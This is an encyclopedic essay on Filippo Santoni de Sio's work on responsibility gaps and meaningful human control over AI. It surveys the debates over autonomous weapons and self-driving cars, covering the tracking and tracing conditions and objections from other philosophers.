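# Filippo Santoni de Sio on Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility for AI

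## The philosopher and the four responsibility gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio is an Italian philosopher of technology who works on responsibility for what AI systems do, human control over them, and human freedom. He began in moral and legal philosophy. According to his profile at Eindhoven University of Technology, he graduated in philosophy at Turin in 2002 and completed his doctorate there in 2008, and the two books and many papers he published while in Italy had nothing to do with technology. In 2012 he moved to TU Delft in the Netherlands, where he taught ethics to engineering students and rose from postdoc to associate professor. He left in 2024 and is now a full professor at Eindhoven. In an interview for Delta's *Humans of TU Delft*, he described his main subject as how technologies change, or should change, our moral concepts.

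A responsibility gap arises when an AI system contributes to an outcome and either no one can fairly be held responsible for it or no one is able to take responsibility for it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide up a version of this idea that dates from 2004. They argue that the term covers at least four problems with different causes, and that most proposed answers address one of them and neglect the rest.

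### Matthias's dilemma

Andreas Matthias was a computer programmer before he turned to philosophy. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from a condition that most moral philosophers accept: a person is responsible for something only if she had knowledge and control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

Ordinary machines fit this condition well. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. A user who burns the house down with a candle that worked normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

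The next premise is that people lose both knowledge and control when systems learn. Someone who writes a program by hand can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test the network and watch what it does. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while already in service, errors become a necessary part of normal operation. In genetic programming, software evolves other software, so the designer no longer writes the final code. At each step, influence over the machine shifts from the designer to the machine's surroundings.

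Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. He also imagines a robot dog which learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. In both cases the manufacturer can reply that the machine changed its own parameters after the sale. So society must either stop using such machines and keep its practice of holding people responsible, or use them and accept a growing class of harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic, because no simpler technology can do their work.

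Matthias makes two concessions that matter for the later debate. He grants that blameless losses are nothing new. For example, if a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. He also concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers. This second concession is larger than it looks, because Matthias reasons that if nobody could predict a particular act, nobody had enough control to be responsible for it. A manufacturer may be unable to predict any particular accident and still know quite well that accidents of that kind will happen.

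### Four gaps instead of one

Philosophers of law have long distinguished several senses of "responsible"; H.L.A. Hart listed four in 1968. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on this tradition to make a revised list, and conclude that Matthias described a gap in only one kind of responsibility, culpability.

**Culpability** is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. To show how AI makes it harder to attribute, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list those involved with a single automated car: its driver, the manufacturer, one company that supplies the digital systems and another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose experience provides data for the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car has an avoidable crash, each of them may have acted wrongly and still have a good excuse, because none could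 individually have predicted or prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry mostly about the consequences. People who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who are angry but have no one they can legitimately blame may also feel helpless or, as the philosopher John Danaher has warned, look for a scapegoat.

**Moral accountability** is a person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others. Most requests for an explanation are harmless (why were you late, why did you turn down that job?), and people want to be able to answer them, because doing so is part of understanding their own conduct and living with others. For example, a doctor who uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis cannot see how it separates positive from negative cases, and to a large extent neither can its designers. She therefore has no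 real answer for a patient who asks for her reasons, even if the diagnosis is correct. Technical opacity is only one cause. Long chains of decision-making also obscure whose reasons prevailed, and companies keep their designs secret even where their own engineers understand them.

**Public accountability** is the duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum, which can question and judge them and may impose consequences. It gives citizens some control over officials, limits corruption and pushes agencies to learn from their failures. The gap has largely organisational causes. Before automation, the case manager who met a citizen at the welfare office had considerable discretion. Automation shifts that discretion to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. They work out of public view, often for a private contractor,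 and the data come from many agencies, so a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not find out whom to ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for US states who could not or would not explain the failures of their welfare systems.

**Active responsibility** is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, rather than to answer for harm afterwards. The authors knew of no earlier work on gaps of this kind. They describe a manager at an IT company who believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting their effects on people's well-being, privacy or political freedom is not her job. She does not see her obligation, but a soldier with a new AI weapon may know his obligations under international law and still break them because he lacks training or cannot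 resist pressure from his superiors. The authors draw part of their explanation from Udo Pesch's work, which found that engineers have no settled idea of their profession's role. An engineer may be unsure whether she is a scientist, a technician or a businessperson, and so whether to aim at truth, innovation or market share.

The word "gap" means different things in these cases. After the crash, nobody deserves blame. The doctor owes her patient an explanation that she cannot give. The IT manager has a duty she could fulfil, and blaming her later may be fair, so a gap in active responsibility can exist without a gap in culpability. The authors say that the four problems are interconnected, and they are right at least in that a manager who recognised her duty might prevent the crash. But an argument that someone is always to blame for an accident would not give the doctor's patient an explanation.

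A gap can therefore also arise without a machine that learns. A government office running simple software written by a contractor can leave citizens without an answer. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands." When an outcome results from small contributions by many people in a bureaucracy or a company, it may be impossible to find one person who satisfies the conditions for blame. Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980, well before Matthias. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that AI produces new versions of it and adds technical opacity, which makes intention, foresight and control even harder to establish. Da Silva (2024) takes a similarly wide view. *Responsibility gaps* surveys alleged gaps in governments, companies and other groups as well as in technology, and defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under the leading theories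 and how much should be assigned according to people's firm intuitions.

### Fatalists, deflationists and solutionists

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the fourfold division to argue against three families of views. One is "fatalism", the idea that the gap is new and intractable. They attribute it to Matthias and to Robert Sparrow, who in 2007 applied the problem to autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers could not predict the act, the commander did not order it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, he concludes that armies may not use such weapons.

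The authors reply that the culpability gap is older than learning machines and that people can narrow it by designing technology and institutions together for what they call meaningful human control. The label "fatalism" suits Sparrow better than Matthias, whose paper ends with a call to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation". He held that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close it, which leaves room for new ones. He was gloomier in an interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), where he spoke of a "responsibility abyss" but added that AI was not the main problem. He pointed to Apple's tax dispute and to chemical companies that go on making poisonous products without answering for it, which is close to the problem of many hands.

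"Deflationism" is the view that the gap is neither new nor a problem. Its crude form is the utilitarian argument that if automated cars kill fewer people, it matters little that nobody is to blame for the remaining deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject this argument because it ignores individual rights and the fair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) presents the more careful form, defending autonomous weapons while taking rights and fairness seriously.

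Simpson and Müller compare robots to a bridge. Before anyone builds a bridge, someone must decide how reliable it has to be, which they call the tolerance level, by weighing the cost of construction, the bridge's value, the likely losses if it fails and who would bear them. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a posted limit of five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, since making it strong enough would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere. Robots will likewise sometimes kill the wrong people without anyone being blameworthy. Simpson and Müller accept this if the civilians exposed to the robots face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and if that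 risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

An example from the philosopher James Lenman introduces the question of fairness. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the total to 11 but raises the risk for one million of the people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject the policy with fewer deaths because nobody could justify it to that million. Robots that lower the risk for every civilian pass this test of fairness, even if they lower the risk much more for the soldiers they replace.

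Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that the tolerance level restates the problem. Lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as people do for bridges, since the usual assumptions about foresight and exclusive control do not hold for systems that many parties shape. Designers and users may also be unable to tell whether an opaque system treats people fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suspect, too, that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves a moral decision to engineers. They note that English courts have moved away from letting doctors alone define medical negligence, partly because professional opinion can serve the profession's own interests.

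The charge of technocracy is the weakest part of this criticism. Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level "a normative concept" and give governments the duty to set it and to test and license the machines. They also hold that when an engineer excusably follows a legal standard that is too lax, responsibility for the loss is public. Engineers will still supply most of the evidence about what is feasible, so a practical worry about bad regulation remains. The charge of begging the question shows that the tolerance level is hard to set. Simpson and Müller would probably agree, since they call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would in fact lower the risk to civilians.

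The objection about opacity is stronger, but it does not defeat Simpson and Müller either. Regulators cannot predict how a drug will affect a given patient, so they approve it by counting side effects across a population. Simpson and Müller make this point with an anti-malarial drug, and a black box can be tested in the same way. Matthias had dismissed such statistics because they guarantee nothing about the single case, but the bridge model does not require a guarantee. Testing is harder when a machine keeps learning after approval, because the system in service is no longer the one the regulator tested. It may be impossible to verify for long that such a machine meets the threshold. That is a reason to forbid some of these machines or to test them continually, but it does not show that the threshold is the wrong standard. A student thesis at Utrecht University, *Robots, Bridges, and Responsibility*,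 also concludes that the criticism fails to refute Simpson and Müller.

The criticism does hold on scope. The tolerance level settles who deserves blame when a system fails. It also bears on public accountability, through the duties of regulators, and on active responsibility, through the engineer's duty to build to the standard. But it gives the doctor's patient no explanation and the IT manager no reason to look beyond the standard. Simpson and Müller were writing about weapons and did not set out to provide either.

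"Solutionism" is the belief that a new technique or a new law will be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that some proposals risk it, though they accept that many of the proposers know they are treating one aspect of a larger problem. One technical proposal they discuss is explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings a user can study and understand. Explainability is not sufficient, because a complex system may be understandable only after the event, to a few specialists with plenty of time, which does not help anyone prevent the harm. It is also not always necessary. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission is culpable if it kills civilians, however opaque the weapon is, and the same goes for a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road.

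Legal responses include no-fault compensation schemes and a proposal, which the European Parliament took up in 2017, to give some machines a form of legal personhood. These determine who pays, but not who did wrong. They also do not restrain risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm, or companies rich enough to treat compensation as a business cost.

### The sceptics since 2021

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the weak step in Matthias's argument. He counts something as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, and who makes no effort to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, whatever the vehicle's autonomy, and so is anyone who acts recklessly or from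 malice. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care. But people who take due care with an ordinary machine are usually blameless too, and Königs finds no clear account in the literature of what conduct autonomy excuses that would otherwise deserve blame. He adds that even if such gaps exist, they are not very worrying, either for people's incentives or for the laws of war.

This objection applies only to the culpability gap, and only to part of it, because Königs expressly sets aside the problem of many hands. The 2021 paper came out before his, but it contains some of the material for an answer. It already accepts that the knowing commander is culpable, and it traces the gap to networks of people as much as to autonomy. In its example of how such a network fails, managers have the technical means to prevent accidents but not the motivation, and drivers have the motivation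 but not the skill. This example is less helpful, because a manager who could prevent a crash and does not care to is careless, and on Königs's test she is to blame. A better example would involve many people who each commit a fault too slight to carry the blame for a death.

Königs claims that responsibility gaps need not worry anyone. Champagne objects, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no sense. The dispute is mostly about a word, since Königs had noted that if one builds the problem into the definition, his thesis simply becomes that there are no responsibility gaps. Danaher goes further than Königs and thinks that some gaps are welcome. When doctors had to ration ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic, any choice left a moral stain on them, and leaving such choices to an algorithm might spare people that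 burden. Matthias told The Irish Times that this would be worse than rolling dice, because an algorithm reflects somebody's values while looking impartial. Danaher's proposal would relieve the doctors of blame, but the family of a patient who got no ventilator would still want to know why, so the gap in moral accountability might well grow.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current notion of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This criticism bears on all four categories, and the shifting sense of "gap" in the 2021 paper lends it some support.

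Maximilian Kiener thinks that the problem is too much responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, because he owes the parents an answer. Kiener's general claim is that a person is answerable for a harm, even without fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He then describes a car that crashes in fog because its software mistakes a brief clearing for a safe road and speeds up, while the owner's new fuel-saving tyres grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and the engineer and the owner are both answerable. With the testers, regulators, interface designers and executives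 included, there is an abundance of responsible people. The difficulty is then practical, because nobody can call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's argument bears most directly on moral accountability, since he defines responsibility as having to answer for one's conduct, and it leaves the question of blame open. He suspects that if people reliably answered for their conduct, blame would be largely unnecessary unless their answers revealed some fault, and he challenges believers in the gap to say what else blame is for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already listed some of its uses, such as discouraging carelessness, affirming shared norms and helping victims obtain redress. The gap they describe can also exist when many people are answerable. Kiener's lorry driver can fulfil his duty to answer by saying that he did his best and failed,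 and Kiener says explicitly that answering does not require a sophisticated account of what happened. The doctor with the opaque diagnostic system can tell her patient the same thing but still cannot explain why the system reached its diagnosis.

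## Meaningful human control, tested on autonomous weapons

Santoni de Sio answers the culpability gap with a theory of meaningful human control, the kind of control over a system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons, and he first applied the theory to weapons.

### A phrase without a definition

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, a doctrine note from the same ministry had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the controlling system applied the laws of war properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, starts from this contrast. The group argued that a promise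 of "human control" excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed three minimum requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

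The group later explained that it coined the phrase to express what growing autonomy in weapons calls into question (Article 36, 2016). It soon took the matter to the UN talks in Geneva, asking in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Delegations from 87 countries attended the treaty's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, meaningful human control became a major theme there, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were already using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so it could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions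 or each attack.

Santoni de Sio had by then begun to write about control with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, a 2014 chapter for a book on robots in film, they argued that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the difficult task is to work out how much people can safely delegate to them. They then edited *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection on remotely controlled weapons. In one chapter, the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon discusses individuals' criminal responsibility for what autonomous drones do. Santoni de Sio drew on that chapter two years later.

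### Borrowing from the free will debate

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, set out to provide the missing theory of meaningful human control. They argued that policy-makers and engineers could not derive laws or design rules from a principle that nobody had defined in detail. Van den Hoven had the initial idea, and Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing.

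They first explain why having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to influence what matters. An operator whose decision does start the attack may still misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. A government also cannot solve the problem by naming a person who will answer for the weapon. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so convicting an operator who lacked them would be unfair and difficult.

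Philosophers have argued for centuries, in debates about free will, over what further control responsibility requires. Incompatibilists think that a person cannot be responsible for an action that has a full causal explanation. Among them, libertarians believe that people have a special power to escape such causes, while sceptics believe that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think that a person can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes.

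Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose a compatibilist theory because it does not base responsibility on a power that only humans have. On such a theory, delegating a decision to a machine need not eliminate responsibility. This argument does not refute libertarians, who can say that a commander who freely chose to launch a weapon is responsible for launching it. But the two authors take no side in the general debate, and mainly want the detailed account of control that recent compatibilists have developed.

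Hobbes and Hume thought it enough that an action comes from the person's own desires and character. A seriously mentally ill person may meet that standard, so later compatibilists require rational control. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published their version, called guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it, which they call the mechanism, is "moderately reason-responsive" and is the person's own.

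A mechanism is reason-responsive if, across a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that she ought to go out and rescue someone in the street, at no serious risk, but is kept indoors by her phobia recognises the reason but cannot act on it. A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means that they see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and base both beliefs on the evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot afterwards blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well enough, but the mechanism is not their own because someone else put it there.

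Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with the mechanism inside one person, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend to include equipment. When a commander acts through an autonomous weapon, the mechanism includes the weapon, its operators and their interfaces, and both conditions apply to this whole socio-technical system.

### Tracking

For the first condition they borrow a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off the television, sure that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and justified, yet he does not know that Federer is champion, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.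 Nozick therefore says that a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The viewer fails the third test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two tests to a military system that must detect whether children are present at a target. The system must report children if, and only if, they are present, including in situations that have not yet occurred.

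They illustrate the point with an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and labels new photographs correctly. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it has learned to detect snow. It correctly labels a wolf in the usual snowy picture. It should also withhold that label from anything that is not a wolf, in a wide variety of surroundings, but it would call a husky in snow a wolf. And it should recognise wolves in equally varied surroundings, but it would probably fail to recognise one on green grass. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the fault.

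The system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. Under the **tracking condition**, a decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the effects. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives and not children, the reasons for and against an attack change, and the system's behaviour must change with them. For systems that work with probabilities, someone has to decide how much reliability is enough. The condition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, and they may be bad ones.

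### Tracing

The second condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. A drunk driver who causes an accident may have been unable to control the car, but she is responsible because responsibility traces back to her choice to drink knowing that she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With complex machines, responsibility can trace back to many people. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to them. He may override the system in certain cases, such as when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. If he never checked whether his cockpit would let him do what he ought to do, and then finds that it does not, he may be responsible for the collision because he failed to check. But he cannot inspect everything himself and has to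 rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did not do their job, the responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's checks reasonably easy.

The **tracing condition** requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react morally in other ways, because of those effects and their own role.

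Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions of meaningful human control but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. Such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

### What this implies for weapons

Judged by these conditions, the robots of 2018 were not fit to start attacks unsupervised on an ordinary battlefield. They could not apply the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the laws of war require, or distinguish civilians who seemed to have joined the fighting from other civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics of autonomous weapons about those machines, but they do not rule out that later ones could meet the conditions.

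Peter Asaro, one of those critics, insists that a human must always make a "near-time" decision to initiate each attack. The two authors reject this as a general requirement, arguing that control in the morally relevant sense does not depend on being close to the event in space or time. They side with Roorda, a legal scholar who holds that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Under such a procedure, commanders will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, they are plainly at fault.

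But they do not think a correct procedure is enough. Saxon had listed what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous drone, including its range and accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators are trained. An order to consider all this does not make a general able to do so. People who lean on computers may also feel less responsible for the result. Good enough training could remove this doubt about what commanders can do in practice, so the disagreement with Roorda is smaller than it first appears.

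Two hard cases test the theory further. In the first, a commander gains a military advantage by deliberately using a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions hold. The weapon responds to her reasons, though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her, and she knows what she is doing. On their view, the attack is a deliberate wrong carried out under meaningful human control. This separates control from right and wrong, but it also means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be unsafe for anyone near the target. The same weapon would fail the tracking condition in the hands of a law-abiding commander who wanted it to spare civilians. The verdict also treats two necessary conditions as if they were sufficient.

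In the second case, nobody means any harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and nobody here does both, so the authors find a responsibility gap.

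That conclusion depends on how one reads "in a position to understand". A programmer who knows the limits could surely work out that people may blame her, and on a generous reading she meets both requirements. The authors find a gap only if they require someone to actually accept responsibility, and they do write that tracing calls for people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes. This requirement makes sense if the aim is prevention, but it would be odd if programmers could escape blame just by not feeling responsible. The case fits better as a gap in active responsibility, a category that Santoni de Sio introduced with Mecacci three years later.

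### Advice to the Swiss government

Santoni de Sio's documented contribution to the policy debate is *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri et al., 2017), a report for Switzerland funded by armasuisse Science + Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry. He was one of six authors and worked mainly on the chapters about technology and ethics. The report aimed to help officials who buy autonomous robotic systems and to inform international discussion, including the CCW talks. The team interviewed 21 experts and held a two-day workshop in Zürich with people from the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

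An evaluator first checks that the machine counts as a robot with some autonomy, then asks whether its makers designed it to do harm, and finally rates it green, amber or red on each criterion. There is no failing score, but the more red and amber ratings a system gets, the more justification the buyer must give. The 2018 theory is stricter, because failing one condition means a system is not under meaningful human control. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) lists 29 criteria for ordinary robots and eight more for those designed to harm. It reports a July 2020 trial of the scheme on four existing robots, including the four-legged ANYmal.

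By 2025 the CCW's expert group had replaced "meaningful human control" in its draft text with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Wood (2026) reports in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. The draft still requires a weapon's effects to be traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

### Which reasons?

The main philosophical objections appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, and most of them concern tracking. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

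Santoni de Sio and others working with the theory had mostly written about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons instead. A drug addict has strong motivating reasons and acts on them, but according to Fischer and Ravizza she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. Since the theory of meaningful human control is plausible because it builds on theirs, it has to use the same kind of reasons.

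This argument is convincing, but it makes the case of the unlawful commander harder to explain. Her weapon responds to her motives but not to the facts that count against the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it fails the tracking condition, even though she is obviously to blame. One could reply that the mechanism includes the commander, who could have responded to those facts by not launching. Ordinary wrongdoers likewise have guidance control because they could have acted on the reasons they ignored. But then almost any weapon would meet the condition, as long as a competent person could have chosen not to use it.

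Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns moral theories on which reasons are the same for everyone. For a classical utilitarian, the prospect of preventing a death is as much a reason for the designer as for the operator, so asking whose reasons a system tracks cannot identify who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Defenders of the framework can reject such moral theories, though many people hold them. They can go back to motivating reasons, but then they can no longer draw on Fischer and Ravizza's work for support. Or they can use tracing alone to assign responsibility, which he prefers. The third option would require little change to the 2018 account, because the statements he quotes that tie tracking to responsibility come from other papers, on automated vehicles, and the 2018 paper already relied on tracing to find the responsible person.

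Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem: even the right reasons may not settle what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. For a military case, Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer might negotiate or punish, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each reason a number and have a computer calculate the best response, but the numbers would be more precise than the reasons are.

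The problem also affects tracing. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites A's age, the doctor still cannot say why age should outweigh everything in favour of patient B, and perhaps it does not. Kozlovski adds that Veluwenkamp's proposal would not help, because normative reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open. The proposal may also require too much of machines. A gambler who tells his car to take him to the casino with his child's college fund has bad reasons, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse.

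A system could satisfy the tracking condition without finding a single right answer, by ruling out unacceptable options and leaving the rest to a person, although Kozlovski warns that systems which recommend nothing in such cases may not be much use. An unsupervised weapon cannot leave the choice to a person. The laws of war forbid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can explain at what point harm becomes excessive. If no person decides close to the time of an attack, somebody has to set that point in advance, for situations they have not seen. Kozlovski does not discuss Asaro, but the argument gives Asaro's position more support than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed.

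### Is the demand workable?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher in Hamburg, thinks some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If a person must control each attack, armies would have to give up anti-missile systems that have long operated without a human in the loop. This objection applies to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, but not to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who did not demand control of each attack.

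Wood objects that people control many things that do not track reasons. He imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition that makes cold dangerous is about to visit, which gives the owner a moral reason to keep the room warm, but he has forgotten it. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply neglected a duty. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons.

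Whether the thermostat is a counterexample depends on the ambiguity Veluwenkamp found, because it follows the owner's motivating reasons but misses a normative one. Wood's positive proposal is also closer to the 2018 account than he suggests. He describes an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A careful commander can send it where there are no building sites, or at night when farmers are not working. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say people can improve tracking by keeping a machine away from situations it cannot handle.

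They disagree about careless use. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and exercises it with gross negligence. Wood is right that the man is to blame, just as Königs's reckless engineer is at fault however unpredictable her vehicle is. But a requirement of meaningful control would protect nobody if the blind shooter could satisfy it. The claim also seems inconsistent with Wood's own condition that users must know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit it accordingly.

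Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets to people. A soldier who sets the limits of an autonomous weapon has to think about the attack beforehand, and the weapon then extends his will. An analyst who approves whatever the software suggests has handed his will over to it, even though he formally makes every decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made the same complaint about an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on.

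## Self-driving cars and the design of controllable systems

Santoni de Sio thought that two worries about autonomous weapons also applied to self-driving cars, even though armies build weapons to kill and cars kill by accident. The first was that people might hand a dangerous activity to a machine that cannot reason morally as they do. The second was that nobody would then answer for the harm.

### The white paper

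In 2016 Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch infrastructure ministry's main roads agency, commissioned TU Delft to write a paper on the ethics of automated driving. Public debate at the time was largely about crash dilemmas, in which a programmer must decide in advance whether a driverless car that can't stop will hit an old person or a young one, or a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. In the resulting paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) says these stories got people interested but thinks they are a poor guide to policy. They assume one distant future, in which fully autonomous cars mix with ordinary traffic and a single person is free to choose how they behave. They also cover only the last moments before a crash. A ministry has earlier choices to make, such as which kinds of automation to allow, on which roads, and who pays when something goes wrong. Making these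 choices well can prevent some of the dilemmas from arising.

He compares three kinds of automation. In the first, a person and the software both drive the same car. This works best when their tasks are clearly divided, so that the software drives only on well-mapped and well-maintained motorways, where the designers and road planners answer for its mistakes, and the person does the rest of the driving. Control is at risk when the software steers and brakes but the driver has to step in if anything unexpected happens. Drivers may trust the car too much or too little, and even a willing driver may not have time to understand what is happening.

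The second is supervised automation, in which small driverless "pods" run at low speed on separate tracks while trained staff monitor them, possibly from a control room. The third, full automation, could in principle remain under meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio doubted this would happen soon. Developers wanted their cars to learn on public roads, which he compared to introducing medicines by trial and error. He preferred special testing zones like those in Fukuoka, Osaka and other Japanese cities, where robots that have already passed laboratory tests operate among people who know about the trial.

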